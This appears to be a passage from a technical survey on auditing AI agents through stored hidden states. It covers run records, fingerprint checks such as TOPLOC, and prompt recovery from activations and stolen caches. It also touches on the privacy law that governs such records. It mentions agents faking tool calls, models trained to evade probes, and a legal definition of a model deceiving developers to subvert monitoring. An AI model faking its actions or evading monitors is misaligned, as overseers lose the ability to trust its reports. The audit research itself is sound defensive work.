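In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) changed the model to make a small record more useful. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router at each layer picks a few of many MLPs for each token. Javat and Kazakov gave the routers a separate running sum of 128 numbers per token. Saving every layer's update to this sum for a 2,048-token text took 15 MiB in one model and 9 MiB in another. From this record, an auditor can calculate exactly how much each earlier update contributed to a later routing score through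 the new pathway, without running the model again. The contributions were less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting an update. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.37 in one model and 0.82 in the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.89 for a method that needs extra gradient calculations. Even a record designed for one kind of question may therefore leave closely related questions that require running the model.

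### What makes a record usable as evidence

A file of vectors is worthless if nobody can tell where they came from. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends saving a run record with every result. It should identify the exact revision of the model and tokenizer, because a repository name can refer to different weights over time. It should also include the software, hardware and generation settings, and hashes of the prompt and the chat template (the fixed text that wraps each message). For hidden states, an auditor also needs the details that caused capture errors earlier, such as the hook point, the numbering of the layers and the number format. An entry for one vector might look like this:

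| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision, with a hash of the weights |
| Input | All token numbers up to the capture, with a hash |
| Source of the input | Copied from the run, or reconstructed later |
| Position | Token 7,412, the last before the tool call |
| Layer | h(20), after both attention and MLP |
| Number format | Two-byte bfloat16 |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, any steering vectors |
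| Environment | Engine version, GPU type, number of GPUs |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. Guo and colleagues used SHA-256 hashes to link each input to its run, its judged outcome and its hidden states, so that nobody could mix up the 100,000 pairs. A hash doesn't protect against someone who controls both the file and its hash, since they can alter the file and compute a new hash. The operator therefore has to give the hash to an outsider at the time of the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also suggests chaining the records, so that deleting one breaks the links to those after it.

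The input-source field comes from Sinha's study of attacks on agents, which labeled every activation by how the researcher obtained the prompt. An exact-prefix capture uses the exact tokens the model had received at that point in the run. A reconstructed-prompt capture uses a prompt rebuilt afterward from saved fields, such as the user's task and the contents of an email. If the rebuilt prompt differs from the original, a probe may detect that difference instead of anything about the agent's decision.

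There is a serious case of this in Sinha's run records. Some early capture prompts contained the proposed tool call and information about the attack, so a monitor could "predict" the call by reading it. This inflated the results, and Sinha removed the leaked text. In the replay tests of whether an attack was present, the activation probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on exact-prefix captures and 0.999 on reconstructed ones. Reconstruction can therefore be good enough, but Sinha could check this only because every record had a label.

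### Why recomputed states differ slightly

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size, hardware or software changes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it always chose the most likely token.

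An auditor who feeds in the saved tokens avoids most of this problem, because the text can't drift and only the small numerical differences remain. When Sinha reran an early set of 60 cases on a different type of chip, two borderline cases changed. An audit that depends on a score just above the threshold should therefore report how much the score varies between reruns. Verbalizations vary more because the verbalizer samples its words, so the auditor should save the verbalizer's output.

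Ong and colleagues measured how closely the last layer's states match when recomputed. For the 2,048th generated token in 2,000 runs, the exponents, which set the scale of each stored number, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096. The worst mismatches were mostly among the smaller values, which usually contribute less to a probe's score.

### Checking that a record came from the claimed model

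Ordinary hashes are useless for comparing a stored state with a recomputed one, because a rounding difference in a single digit changes the hash. TOPLOC instead saves a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. Once every 32 tokens, it encodes the 128 largest values in the last layer's state, with their positions, in 258 bytes. The full last-layer states for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 KB.

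To check a fingerprint, a verifier feeds the same text into the claimed model and compares the values. The main rule allows at most 38 of the 128 exponents to differ:

| What differed between the original run and the check | Exponents that differed, of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type, number of GPUs or attention code | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
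| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses quantization, which providers use to save money. Their method, Activation-DiFR, saves random projections of the hidden states. It detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two output tokens.

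None of these fingerprints can prove that the model wrote the text. Someone could write a transcript by hand, run it through the model and save valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe activation fingerprints as proof only that a text and its states are consistent. This matters for investigations like METR's, which found faked tool calls, because a fingerprint computed afterward would match a faked transcript as well as a real one. Fingerprints sent to an outsider during the run would at least expose later edits. Investigators would still need logs from the systems that execute commands to establish which ones ran.

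### Recovering prompts from hidden states

A hidden state stored as 4,096 unlabeled numbers can often be enough to identify the prompt that produced it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts have zero probability of giving a transformer the same hidden state at the last token, provided that its weights start from random values drawn from a continuous distribution and it trains for a finite number of gradient steps. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and assumes exact numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that real models use numbers of limited precision. To address this gap, Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for matching states. They found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and quantizing the weights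 of several models did not create any.

That result alone doesn't provide a way to recover the prompt. The researchers' algorithm for doing so, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the stored states at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, because a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Suppose it has already recovered "The patient has" and the next stored state is (0.4, 1.2). It runs possible next words through the model. "Asthma" gives (0.9, 0.3), which doesn't match, but "diabetes" gives (0.4, 1.2), so the next word is "diabetes". The algorithm uses gradients to choose which words to try first.

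SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, taking about nine minutes each and trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. If the time per token stayed the same, a 10,000-token transcript would take about six days on one GPU. That is slow for mass surveillance but practical for recovering one particular conversation.

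Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. Most errors involved common function words, while content words were almost always right. After one wrong token, the later states no longer match, so a thief could tell which reconstructions to trust without seeing the originals.

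The need for the weights protects a closed model's records from some outsiders, but not from the developer's own staff or from someone who steals both the records and the weights. However, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents attacks on deep layers, some of which don't require access to the weights. Keeping only the last token's state probably makes it harder to recover the input. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work, though their proof implies that the last token's state contains the information needed.

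Adding noise to the stored states gives limited protection. SIPIT still works if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* tested a defense based on differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, and recovered text similar in meaning to the prompt even when the noise had badly damaged the model's output. Noise strong enough to hide a prompt would probably also make the vectors useless as audit evidence.

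The same risk applies to the key-value cache, where a serving engine stores the keys and values it computes from hidden states. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to recover a user's input from a stolen cache. The simplest is to add an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and let the model continue. A defense called KV-Cloak scrambles the cache with reversible matrix operations. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that it reduces the reconstructions to random noise with little loss of accuracy. Scrambling or encrypting an audit archive would also protect it from thieves, but whoever holds the key could still read it.

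### Sensitive traits, retention and redaction

Hidden states may also reveal things that users never wrote, such as a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language, which Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizations helped to identify. An archive of hidden states is useful to auditors mainly because they can run new analyses on it later, but this also creates its main privacy risk. An operator could train a new probe for a trait such as age years later and apply it to every past user.

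Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should have the same legal protection as the prompts they encode. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which held that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion was about information from training data and did not consider hidden states computed from a user's prompt. Their argument is technical, not a legal ruling, but it is hard to see why a file should have weaker protection than the prompt someone can recover from it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organizations to keep personal data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary".

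Anyone with the model can recompute hidden states from the text, so an operator could delete them after a few days and keep them longer only after an incident. This policy adds little risk if the transcript would exist anyway. If the user has a right to have the transcript deleted, the operator also has to delete the hidden states and any verbalizations made from them.

Redacting part of a hidden-state record is harder than deleting the whole record. Undercurrent can remove chosen fields from its logs, and it hides the prompt text by default when it sends them to another server. These measures don't protect the text if a custom probe saves the vectors alongside the logs. Deleting the vectors at a person's name isn't enough either, because attention copies information from the name to later positions, as it did from "Marta" to "Quill" in the earlier example. To remove the name completely,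 the operator has to replace it in the text and recompute every later state. The new states would then come from a different run, which makes them poor evidence about the original.

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) measured the cost of a similar operation, removing one record from models that compress their context into a running memory. The method returns to a checkpoint from before the record and replays everything that came after the record. In all 80 test contexts for a Kimi model, the result exactly matched a memory built without the record. In a context with 128 records, removing the newest took almost no time, while removing the oldest took 6.70 seconds, about as long as starting again. Keeping only every sixteenth checkpoint cut storage from 5.22 to 0.36 GiB but raised the estimated average replay time to 3.89 seconds. The method removes the record only from the model's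 working memory, so an operator would still have to find any copies in logs and backups.

### What outside auditors need

Sinha notes that nobody outside the developer can get activations from most frontier agents, because the agents are available only through an API. If a developer handed over stored hidden states, an auditor could train probes and check published results. But the records would expose users' text, and the shape of the files alone would reveal the model's width and number of layers. To test causes, the auditor would still need to run the model, which METR has asked for. Ideally the auditor would also be allowed to attach hooks, but developers have reason to keep the weights where nobody can copy them.

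Jin and colleagues offer a way to check a provider's computation without seeing the weights. During a run, the provider saves the activations at the edges of blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the client. The client later picks some blocks at random. A secure enclave then loads those layers, recomputes them and reports only whether the results agree within a small tolerance. The enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with unnoticed. If 10% of the blocks were wrong, 20 independent random checks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

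This kind of check shows that the provider ran the agreed model on the agreed input, but not what the activations mean. An enclave could perhaps also run an auditor's probe and release only the scores. The developer would then want proof that the scores didn't leak users' data, and the auditor might not want the developer to see the probe, in case someone trained the model to evade it. The design also assumes that the enclave is secure.

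*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses random audits to make cheating risky. The provider publishes a hash of its model, logs the scores behind each choice of token (about 1 KB per token) and sends the user a hash of the log. An auditor sends queries that look like anyone else's, then reveals its identity and demands proof. The provider has to commit to its log before it knows who is asking, so it can't behave well only for auditors.

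Outside evaluators can answer some useful questions without technical access. Redwood Research proposes that they verify how much successive computation each company's near-frontier models can do without writing readable text. Evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture; interviews with employees, together with a way for employees to report false claims, could be enough. This might establish a fact many employees know, such as a change in architecture, but not what a model represented in a particular run.

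### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs of events, not of internal states. Article 12, which doesn't mention activations, says high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, they must also include, among other things, "the period of each use of the system" and the input data that led to a match. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period "of at least six months".

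Separate rules in Article 55 require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents. Activation findings could count as relevant information, but the article doesn't require anyone to record them. The European Commission has broader powers when it evaluates a model itself, because Article 92 lets it request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems wide enough to cover running a model with hooks, though it doesn't mention them explicitly.

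California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident", and whether it involved internal use. When developers publish the safety documents that the law requires, they may make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but this duty doesn't cover transcripts or hidden states.

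The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to keep test results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Such a rule would encourage developers to save prompts, settings and model versions, but it wouldn't require them to store activations. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

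SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Applying this definition can mean deciding whether a model was deceptive or merely mistaken, and Anthropic turned to activations for this kind of question in its own incidents. But a developer can comply with the reporting rule without keeping activations or a model that could recompute them.
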